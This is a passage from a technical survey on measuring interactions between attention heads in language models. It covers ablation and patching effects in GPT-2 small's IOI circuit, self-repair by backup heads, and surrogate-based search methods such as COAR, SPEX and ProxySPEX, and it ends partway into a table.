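Gould and colleagues used all three measures on a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They calculated what share of the head's benefit to the model's predictions came from text that calls for this step. With resample ablation, the share was 33% for direct effects, 30% for total effects and 6% for indirect effects. The head therefore seems to do this mainly by writing directly to the logits.

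In a second invented example, A directly adds 3 to the logit difference and B adds 1, but B's contribution rises to 3 when A is ablated.

| | Chain | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 4 | 4 |
| A ablated | 0 | 3 |
| B ablated | 0 | 3 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of A | 0 | 3 |
| Indirect effect of A | 4 | −2 |
| Total effect of A | 4 | 1 |
| Interaction $I$ | 4 | −2 |

In both columns the interaction equals A's indirect effect. This is no accident. Let A write $a$, or $a_0$ when ablated, and let B write $b(a)$, or $b_0$ when ablated. If the output is the sum of the two, then

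$$I = [a + b(a)] - [a + b_0] - [a_0 + b(a_0)] + [a_0 + b_0] = b(a) - b(a_0),$$

which is the change in B's output caused by ablating A.

The measures from earlier sections also differ on the chain. The two activations have a nonzero covariance across prompts, because B's output is a function of A's. The subset interaction is 4. But the generalised covariance of MacLeod and colleagues is zero, because their procedure patches in both activations, so B does not recompute and the output is a sum.

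### What patching a single head measures

Causal dependence also affects experiments that patch only one head, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues show with a short derivation. Let $h$ be the head's output on the clean prompt and $h'$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the corresponding values of everything else in the stream just after that layer's heads have written to it. This remainder bypasses the head and consists of the contributions of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the logit difference that the later layers compute from $r$ and $h$.

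Denoising restores the head in a corrupted run and measures $Y(r',h) - Y(r',h')$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect. Noising corrupts the head in a clean run and measures $Y(r,h) - Y(r,h')$, the natural indirect effect. Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(r,h) - Y(r',h) - Y(r,h') + Y(r',h').$$

This is the two-head interaction $I$, with the bypass replacing the second head. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run therefore gives the pure effect plus the component's interaction with everything that bypasses it.

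("Indirect" here refers to the effect of the prompt that passes through the head, and it includes whatever the head writes straight to the logits. To avoid confusion with the indirect effect above, the two quantities are the pure effect and the measured effect from here on.)

The earlier bound on this interaction, a product of two distances and a curvature, comes from writing it in a second form. Let $\delta_h = h - h'$ and $\delta_r = r - r'$, and let $g(s,t)$ be the output when the stream equals $r' + h' + s\,\delta_h + t\,\delta_r$. The four runs are the corners $s,t = 0$ or 1. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once in each direction gives

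$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_h^\top \bar H\,\delta_r, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_h\|\,\|\delta_r\|\,\max\|H\|,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram between the four corners, and the maximum is over the same region. For example, if the output is a product $xy$, the head moves $x$ by 2 and the bypass moves $y$ by 3, the interaction is 6. If the later layers are linear, it is zero however far the patch moves the stream.

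Bringing the two prompts closer together shrinks both distances. Halving the gap roughly halves the pure effect but quarters the interaction. The measurements are consistent with this. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by pure effect and by measured effect had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.60 on a gender-bias task and 0.51 on a task that involves completing a span of years. On the year task in GPT-2 XL it was 0.10, below the 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium. These correlations cover every head in the model, so they partly reflect reshuffling among heads that hardly matter.

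Interactions are also rare in some of the models researchers use to test their methods. Tracr compiles simple programs into transformers with known workings. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input. A method that recovers circuits well in compiled models may therefore fail on interactions in trained ones.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

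Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template with three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
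| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but the interaction cancels nearly all of it. This is likely because the corrupted prompt does not contain "Mary", so when L9H9 writes "Mary" there, later heads have no "Mary" to attend to and neither duplicate its output nor oppose it. In the clean run they do both. For the name mover L9H6, the interaction more than cancels the pure effect, so ablating the head raises the logit difference by 0.47.

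The induction and duplicate-token heads show the opposite pattern. Their signal is useful only to later heads processing a prompt with a repeated name, so restoring that signal in a corrupted run has almost no effect. Ranking by pure effect would drop nearly all the induction and duplicate-token heads from a 26-head circuit, while ranking by measured effect puts L9H6 near the bottom, so neither ranking is a corrected version of the other.

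The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the choice of ranking. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 even when heads are ranked by measured effect. These effects are also averages over prompts, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than its mean.

### Heads in series

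Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated pairs of heads, because interactions with the whole bypass do not identify a head's partners. They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply their signal. They define the pair term with the opposite sign to $I$, but the values here follow the sign of $I$, so a positive value is AND-like. All 36 interactions were positive, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503, with the largest between L5H5 and L8H6. A chain of heads should produce positive interactions, and the result fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues had drawn by other means.

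The S-inhibition heads also steer the two negative name movers, so these pairs are in series too. Yet all eight interactions were negative, from −0.112 to −0.630, and the formula for a chain explains why. Ablating L8H6 halves the harm that each negative name mover does, from 1.25 to 0.62 and from 0.83 to 0.41, so $b(a) - b(a_0)$ is negative. A negative interaction can therefore mean either that one head backs up another or that one head feeds another that does harm. Telling these apart also requires the single effects.

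Interactions between large sets can be bigger than any of these. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44, so the two sets have an interaction of $4.75 + 1.44 - 3.68 = 2.51$. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated. This is a crossover in the average logit difference, so no increasing change of scale applied to those averages would remove it. On 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts, ablating all 144 heads also lowered the logit difference by less than ablating the circuit alone.

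### Cross-layer interaction under weight ablation

Instead of replacing a component's output, a researcher can edit the weights through which the component writes to the stream, so that it no longer writes in certain directions. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives the interaction between two such edits in different layers. As with patching, the interaction is the double integral of a mixed second derivative of the logit difference, here taken as each edit goes from zero to full strength. The earlier edit changes what the later component reads, but the later edit has no effect on the earlier component's input.

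The formula is exact, but turning it into a useful limit on the size of an interaction is much harder. Khemais bounds how strongly one attention head's output can respond to a change at one earlier token, and the bound held at all 12 places checked in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But a version that uses the actual activations was 12 to 111 times larger than the response it limits, and a version that uses only the weights was typically more than 100,000 times larger. Multiplying such factors across several layers would probably give a number too large to be useful. The proposed chain of bounds also covers only the layers between the two components, though the layers after the second can combine the two changes nonlinearly too. Curvature arguments are therefore better at showing when an interaction must vanish than at predicting its size.

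Khemais also directly measured the interaction between one head and one MLP layer on each of three IOI prompts in the same model. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the two individual effects. Three pairs are too few for any general claim, but they show that cross-layer interactions aren't unique to GPT-2.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that ablating all three name movers barely hurt the model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing with whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families, but it was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts. They traced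 part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales what is left of the residual stream after an ablation, and part to small sets of neurons.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the IOI case in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.30, so the interaction is $0.28 + 0.30 - 1.30 = -0.72$. They also recorded how much each group of heads wrote directly to the logit difference.

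| Direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the backups, but in their own figures the other 133 heads restore slightly more. Those heads include the two negative name movers, L10H7 among them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers changes L10H7's effect from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27. Much of the repair may therefore come from heads that stop lowering the logit difference.

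### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

A backup head that does nothing until the name movers are removed looks irrelevant when it is ablated alone. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows.

This growth adds up every interaction that links the head to the removed set. Let $L(M)$ be the output lost when a set $M$ is ablated, and split it into subset interactions, this time with the intact model as the starting point:

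$$L(M) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne T \subseteq M} J(T).$$

The effect of a head $u$ after the removal of a set $S$ is $L(S \cup u) - L(S)$. Every term $J(T)$ without $u$ appears in both losses and cancels, which leaves the terms that contain $u$. One of these is $J(u) = L(u)$, the effect of $u$ in the intact model. Subtracting it gives

$$\big[L(S \cup u) - L(S)\big] - L(u) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq S} J(R \cup u).$$

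With three name movers there are seven terms: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads. If $u$ takes over only when all three name movers are ablated, the pair and triple terms are zero, and a search through pairs would miss the interaction. Measuring the sum of the terms takes two ablations per candidate, however large $S$ is, but it doesn't identify which terms are responsible, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

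The published score differs from this sum. For each ablation, Gong and colleagues compute the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. The score is the increase in that variance, so a head whose effect only changed sign would score zero despite a large interaction.

They set aside the name movers and tested the ranking on the remaining 141 heads, eight of which are the known backups. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

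| Ranking of heads by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth, pair terms only | 0.927 |
| Growth, all terms | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output sizes | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last position to the right name | 0.96 |

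Growth finds the backups clearly better than the attribution scores, which rate each head of the intact model by itself. Most of the gain comes from pairs, since the higher-order terms add only 0.014. The scores in the last two rows also come from the intact model. One of them measures statistical dependence, as a second-order Ursell function does, and it finds the backups almost as well as growth does, without any ablation. Part of its success reflects depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, its AUC falls to 0.776, compared with 0.909 for growth.

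#### The matched-set control

The backups' growth depends on which heads are removed and not just on how badly the model is damaged. To test this, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the loss of logit difference, the overall change in the output and the depth of the heads. On new prompts, they removed these sets and ranked heads by growth to pick out the backups, which gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. Removing the name movers gave about 0.94. LayerNorm does not explain the growth here either. With its divisors fixed at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

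The labels are somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five backups from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Growth found these with an AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single ablation. Growth's score is reassuring, but single ablation's low score is weak evidence against it, because choosing heads that contribute little makes single ablation look bad by construction.

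Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. Across four groups of removed heads and three prompt formats, the correlation between growth and how much each head contributed to the repair averaged 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, then ten more chosen by the method being tested. Removing heads chosen by growth did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, but removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much. Growth provides information that intact-model scores cannot provide in principle, but so far it has a clear practical advantage over them only on IOI.

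### Two accounts of the backup heads

The two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether the backups respond at all. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backups' combined direct contribution triples when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers changed the effects of three of the four backups that most resemble them (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) by at most 0.02. Other backups did respond, with the effect of L10H2 growing from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of L11H2 going from −0.36 to 0.24.

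To ablate a head, Gong and colleagues set its output to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues substituted its output from a paired prompt with unrelated names. The substitution keeps any constant signal and changes mainly the information about names. This difference in method probably isn't the whole explanation, because Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with three other replacements, including activations sampled from other IOI prompts, and the AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. However, they sampled one activation per head, from any position in any prompt, and used it throughout, so the sampled replacement differed from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' paired one.

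The difference in what the studies measured may matter more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recorded the signed change in the logit difference. Gong and colleagues' score covers the whole vocabulary, and they report that less than 1% of each backup's effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head's effect could therefore grow a lot on Gong and colleagues' score and hardly at all on the logit difference. An AUC of 0.941 is also compatible with several backups barely responding, since only four of the eight ranked among the top eight heads.

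The label "backup" is also loose. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads because their effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed, but a head that had been contributing steadily all along would also pass that test. The label probably covers both heads that take over and heads that were already contributing. Repeating Gong and colleagues' procedure with paired resampling and the signed logit difference would show how many heads are of each kind.

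### The intact model or the damaged one

No ordinary prompt switches the name movers off, so a backup's growth may not be a fact about the working model. It still matters to anyone who wants to delete a behaviour by removing heads, because they need to know what will take over. But the small loss after ablation is a poor guide to what the name movers do on ordinary prompts. In the intact model they contribute 2.52 directly to a logit difference of 2.57. Removing them lowers that difference by only 0.28, which measures how replaceable they are.

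Still, there is reason to think the interaction is more than a product of damage. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Those models were never trained with parts missing, so the mechanisms behind the compensation presumably serve some purpose on ordinary text.

Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' outputs gradually. When they cut these outputs by a quarter, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8%, compared with 7.7% at a half, 11.4% at three quarters and 15.0% at full removal. The increase is almost exactly proportional to the reduction, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. The backups are therefore already sensitive to the name movers in the intact model, and ablation makes that sensitivity visible by taking the reduction to its extreme.

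That doesn't establish that the backups make up for weak name movers on real prompts. If they do, their contribution should be higher on prompts where the name movers happen to contribute less. The correlation that recovered the backups so well doesn't show whether this happens, because Gong and colleagues used its absolute value, which is the same whether the two groups rise together or one rises as the other falls.

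## Finding interactions among many heads

The experiments on the IOI circuit could test particular pairs of heads because earlier work had already identified the heads that matter. A researcher studying a new task has no such list, and scores for single heads are an unreliable way to make one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that when several components are patched together, every pair and larger subset of them can add an interaction, so the single scores may not predict the joint result.

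### The cost of testing every set

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples.

| Heads in the set | Number of sets | Time to ablate each set once | Error of one subset interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 4 minutes | 1.4σ |
| 2 | 10,296 | 5 hours | 2σ |
| 3 | 487,344 | 10 days | 2.8σ |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 11 months | 4σ |
| 5 | 481,008,528 | 26 years | 5.7σ |

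The times assume 1.7 seconds per ablation, the time Butler and colleagues needed to run 120 questions through an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor. GPT-2 small would run faster, but newer models have more heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 178 million triples.

The last column follows from inclusion and exclusion. The subset interaction of $k$ heads adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances add whatever the signs, so

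$$\mathrm{Var}\,[I(S)] = 2^k\sigma^2.$$

Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and a researcher wants to estimate an interaction among $k$ heads with a standard error of 0.05. Averaging over $N$ prompts gives each of the $2^k$ outputs a standard error of $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N}$. If these errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of $2^{k/2}\sigma$, so each output must be averaged over $400 \times 2^k$ prompts. The total is $400 \times 4^k$ runs, or 6,400 for a pair of heads and 409,600 for a set of five.

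Using the same prompts for every ablation reduces the error in the estimated interaction. Half the outputs enter the formula with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, so any error common to all of them cancels, leaving the variation of the interaction itself from prompt to prompt.

Searching through many sets also turns up large terms by chance. Even if no heads interacted, the largest of 10,296 noisy pair terms would typically be about $8\sigma$, and the largest triple term about $14\sigma$. (This treats the terms as independent, which is only roughly true.) Anyone who reports the strongest interactions from a search should therefore measure them again on new prompts.

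### Linear surrogates and their successors

An approach that takes less compute is to ablate random sets of components and fit a surrogate, a simpler function that predicts the output from the list of intact components. Each ablation then provides information about every component.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this with a linear surrogate. Their method, COAR, uses least squares to fit a constant and one weight per component. They tested it mainly on image classifiers, where the output was the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. For the smallest classifier, the components were 2,306 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors), and the researchers ran 50,000 ablations per image, each setting a random 10% of the filters to zero. On new ablations of the same size, the predicted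 and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.74. They also applied COAR to two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

The weights do not exclude interactions. If each component stays intact with probability $p$, independently of the others, the best weight for component $i$ is

$$w_i = \sum_{R \ni i} p^{|R|-1}\, I(R),$$

so it includes a share of every interaction that involves $i$. For the AND-like pair near the start, each head's weight is 3.6 when $p = 0.9$ and 2 when $p = 0.5$. For the OR-like pair the weights are 0.4 and 2. With half the components ablated, a linear fit thus gives the same weights to two heads that need each other and two heads that can replace each other.

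COAR predicts well for such a simple method, but its results show how far these models are from additive. A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. The output after a given ablation is not random, and 50,000 ablations are plenty for estimating 2,307 numbers, so most of that 45% probably comes from interactions. In a larger image model, Shah and colleagues compared COAR with the effects of ablating filters one at a time in the intact model. If the model were additive, both methods would give the same scores. With 5% of the filters ablated, predictions from the single-filter effects had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.65 for COAR's predictions.

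Later surrogates allow for interactions. In a 2025 workshop paper, Mammeri and Gagné replaced COAR's linear function with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which combines learned functions of a single variable. They identify interactions from the KAN's mixed derivatives, which are zero if the function is additive. In preliminary results on image classifiers, the KAN predicted better than the linear function.

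The interactions found in a surrogate describe the model only to the extent that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, fitted KANs as surrogates for transformers that classify sprays of particles from collisions, perturbing the input particles rather than the heads. With one block of ordinary attention, the surrogate explained nearly all the variance in the model's response. With eight blocks, the median share explained fell to between 85% and 88%, depending on the type of spray, even though each surrogate had at most 32 inputs and 50,000 perturbations to learn from.

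### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for large Fourier coefficients instead of fitting a general function. It uses Fourier coefficients rather than subset interactions because the noise in their estimates doesn't grow with the size of the set. A coefficient estimated from $m$ random ablations has an error of about $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outputs.

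The advantage is smaller than it sounds for a researcher who wants to find ANDs. An AND of five heads that adds $c$ to the output produces 32 Fourier coefficients of size only $c/32$. Converting back to subset interactions multiplies by $2^k$:

$$I(T) = (-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S \supseteq T} F(S),$$

so an error in one five-way coefficient returns 32 times larger.

SPEX runs ablations in batches of 256, one for each setting of eight on/off switches. Each component is connected to a random selection of the switches and stays intact if an odd number of them are on. From the outputs, SPEX computes 256 sums, each combining the coefficients of many sets of components. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.

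To identify the set behind a large sum, SPEX reverses the states of certain components and repeats the batch. The sum changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the reversed components. Reversing one component at a time would take $n$ repeats for $n$ components. Kang and colleagues instead choose the reversals from an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair garbled digital messages, and need only about $5\log n$ repeats for sets of up to five. With 100 inputs, SPEX takes roughly 20,000 model runs to look for interactions up to order five, although there are 75 million sets of exactly five.

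### ProxySPEX step by step

Twenty thousand runs are still expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues introduced later in 2025, gets by with about a tenth as many by using decision trees as the surrogate:

1. Draw random sets of components to leave intact, including each component with probability one half, and record the output for each set.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "Is head A intact?" and predicts an output at the end of each branch. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate fit on data held back from it, selects the depth and number of trees.
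3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of each tree exactly, and add them up over all the trees.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. As an option, refit their values to the recorded outputs if this improves the cross-validated predictions.

Step 3 works from the ends of the branches upwards. At each question, for each set of heads, let $F_0$ be the set's coefficient in the "ablated" branch and $F_1$ its coefficient in the "intact" branch. In the combined tree, that set has the coefficient $(F_0 + F_1)/2$, and the same set with the head the question is about added has the coefficient $(F_0 - F_1)/2$.

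A tree for the AND-like pair first splits on head A and predicts 0 if A is ablated. If A is intact, the tree splits on B and predicts 0 if B is ablated and 4 if B is intact. The split on B gives a constant of 2 and a coefficient of −2 for B. Combining these with the 0 from the branch where A is ablated gives a constant of 1 and coefficients of −1 for A, −1 for B and 1 for the pair. These four numbers reproduce all four outputs. A coefficient changes sign once for each intact head in its set, so the output with both heads intact is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$.

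*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a more recent method, ProxySHAP, which computes the chosen interaction index directly from the trees, without using Fourier coefficients. It then uses the sampled ablations to estimate the trees' errors and correct the index. With enough well-spread samples, its estimates approach the true values even if the trees fit imperfectly. ProxySPEX has no such guarantee, so errors in its trees may carry over into the interactions it reports.

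### Functions that break the assumptions

Both methods assume sparsity, meaning that a few coefficients account for most of the output's variation. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail without it. Whether a function is sparse depends on the terms used to describe it. An AND of 20 heads has one subset interaction but 1,048,576 Fourier coefficients, all of the same tiny size. Random ablation would hardly ever reveal this interaction anyway, because all 20 heads stay intact in only about one in a million draws.

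ProxySPEX also relies on hierarchy, the assumption that if a set has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets should too. To measure how often this holds, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the $k$ largest coefficients, removed one member at a time from each, and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the $k$ largest. The rate was above 80% in 20 examples from a task of judging film reviews and in 20 from a task of matching captions to images.

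Part of this hierarchy comes from using Fourier coefficients, since even a pure AND of three heads has equally large coefficients for every single head and pair. Hierarchy among Fourier coefficients is therefore no evidence that the components have effects of their own. For the same reason, ProxySPEX can find heads that do nothing alone. Aghilar and colleagues found three heads that had almost no effect when restored one at a time, but these heads would still show an average effect over random ablations, unless they did harm in other contexts.

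An XOR of five components breaks hierarchy because its only coefficient, apart from the constant, is for all five together. A tree-fitting algorithm chooses each split by how much it improves the prediction, but splitting on whether one of the components is intact doesn't change the average output until the other four are known. Butler and colleagues tested trees on sums of ten such XORs, each of five randomly chosen components, and the trees did poorly.

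However, trees can detect an interaction even when hierarchy is incomplete, because they need only one route to it from a large single effect. The crossover between the IOI circuit and the rest of GPT-2 small's heads is an example. Treating each group as a single component gives Fourier coefficients with magnitudes of 1.75 for the circuit, 0.09 for the rest and 0.63 for the pair. The coefficient for the rest is far smaller than the pair's, which violates hierarchy. But a tree would split on the circuit first because its coefficient is large, and the rest would then have an effect in both branches.

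### Words are not heads

Most of the evidence for SPEX and ProxySPEX comes from masking parts of the input. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini answered a trivial variant of the trolley problem wrongly 92% of the time. Scores for single words attributed the errors to "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors.

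The evidence on heads is much thinner and comes from one experiment by Butler and colleagues.

| | Words, sentences and image patches | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on new ablations | 15–25% better than a linear fit | Not reported |
| Hierarchy | Above 80% | Not measured |
| Coefficients needed | About 200 | Not measured |
| Choosing what to remove | Larger changes in output than with a linear fit | Higher accuracy after pruning than with a linear fit |

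Words and heads differ in ways that could affect both assumptions. Masking one word doesn't change the others, but removing a head changes the input to later heads, which can compensate for the loss. Results on words are a reason to try the method on heads, but they don't show that it finds the right interactions there.

### Heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

For the experiment on heads, Butler and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate groups. Each group contains 96 heads, which form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples. For each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads. For each subset, they set the outputs of the other heads in the group to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Collecting the data for one group took about two and a half hours.

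Butler, Kang and colleagues then asked which heads to keep when only a given number can remain. They used ProxySPEX to search for the subset with the highest predicted accuracy. They compared it with the subset chosen by LASSO, a linear fit that pushes small weights to zero, and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. On 111 held-out questions, the model was more accurate with the ProxySPEX subset than with either alternative, at every pruning level and in all three groups of layers. The researchers add that pruning can improve the model's accuracy on the task.

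The comparison with LASSO matters most because both methods learned from the same 5,000 ablations. It suggests that at least some of the fitted interactions generalise to new questions, but it doesn't show that any particular interaction is real. There were also only 111 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

Squaring the Fourier coefficients splits the variance of the fitted function into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Single-head effects dominated in the early layers. Interactions made up a larger share of the variance in the deeper groups, and most of that share came from heads in the same layer. This is more than random placement would produce, since only 1,488 of the 4,560 pairs, about a third, lie within one layer.

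This result is slightly odd because heads in the same layer cannot read one another's output. Their interactions must arise afterwards, in the normalisation, in later layers or in the final step from logits to a right or wrong answer. As the earlier examples showed, heads can interact in their effects on accuracy even when their effects on the logits add.

The ablation method also creates interactions between heads in the same layer. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues multiplied the rest of the layer's output by 32 divided by the number of intact heads. Restoring one head therefore reduces the weight of all the others in its layer. If the output were otherwise additive, within-layer interactions would account for only about 3% of the variance, so this rescaling cannot be the main cause. But it could hide the heads' effects. If every head in a layer wrote the same vector,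 any one of them would produce the same output after rescaling as all 32 together, so none would appear to matter.

The shares also describe the trees rather than the model, so if the trees missed the more complicated interactions in the early layers, those layers would look more additive than they are. Each group covers only three neighbouring layers, so it can't contain two heads that are three layers apart, such as L5H5 and L8H6, the strongest measured pair in GPT-2 small's IOI chain.

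### Three groups of heads that nearly add up

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026), a study of a closely related model, seems to suggest the opposite. It examines contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in its prompt. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", for example, a model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Zheng and Shi used 19 types of relation, such as country and capital or object and colour, and measured the logit difference between the right answer and the distracting one.

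They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose ablation reduces the distraction and sorted them into three non-overlapping groups: heads found by searching across all relations, further heads for a family of related relations, and further heads for one relation. They set each combination of groups to zero and fitted a regression to the change in the logit difference. With one effect per group, the regression explained 57.2% of the variance. Adding all interactions between groups raised this only to 57.8%, and the two versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.995. The increase was similarly small in two other models, from 52.3% to 52.8% in Mistral-7B and from 55.3% to 56.0% in Qwen2.5-7B.

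Zheng and Shi conclude that the effects are approximately additive. Their regression coefficients for Llama give a less tidy picture.

| Groups ablated | Sum of the single effects | Joint effect | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and family | 3.23 | 3.65 | 13% |
| General and relation | 3.38 | 3.80 | 12% |
| Family and relation | 1.62 | 1.71 | 5% |
| All three | 4.11 | 5.12 | 25% |

Ablating all three groups raises the logit difference by a quarter more than the single ablations predict. This would happen if the groups partly compensated for each other in copying the distracting word.

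Both descriptions of the data are correct, because $R^2$ gives interactions very little weight. The additive fit absorbs part of every interaction into the single effects, which raises the effect of the general heads from 2.49 to 2.94, and $R^2$ squares what remains. In Fourier form, the squared coefficients sum to 2.74 for the single groups and 0.03 for all the interactions. The interactions therefore make up 1% of the variance that the groups explain, although they make up 20% of the joint effect. A researcher can ignore them when predicting a typical ablation, but not when ablating all three groups together.

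The regression also leaves 42% of the variance unexplained. It uses the same coefficients for every relation, so if two groups interacted positively on some relations and negatively on others, the difference would count as unexplained variance, not as interaction.

### Why some experiments look additive

Ablating heads in groups hides the interactions within each group. An 80-head group, the size Zheng and Shi use in most of their experiments, contains 3,160 pairs. Ablating the whole group combines the interactions among all these pairs, and among every larger set of heads in the group, into a single effect. Grouping heads by function would make this problem worse if heads that can replace one another tend to be in the same group.

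But large groups aren't always additive, as the split between the IOI circuit and the remaining heads showed. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) makes another such comparison, ablating selected heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 5.8, while the separate effects added up to 7.6. In the other models, the joint effect and the sum differed by at most 0.36. None of these measurements has been replicated.

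The interactions found also depend on which output is measured. The entrainment study measured a logit difference and the US history experiment measured accuracy, so the two Llama results do not contradict each other. Recording the logits in the history experiment would show how many of its within-layer interactions remain when the output is measured in logits instead of accuracy.

The third influence is the size of the intervention. Suppose the output is an AND of two heads, each left intact with probability $p$. The interaction then accounts for a share $(1-p)/(1+p)$ of the output's variance. For an OR, the share is $p/(2-p)$.

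| Heads left intact | AND | OR | One AND and one OR of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
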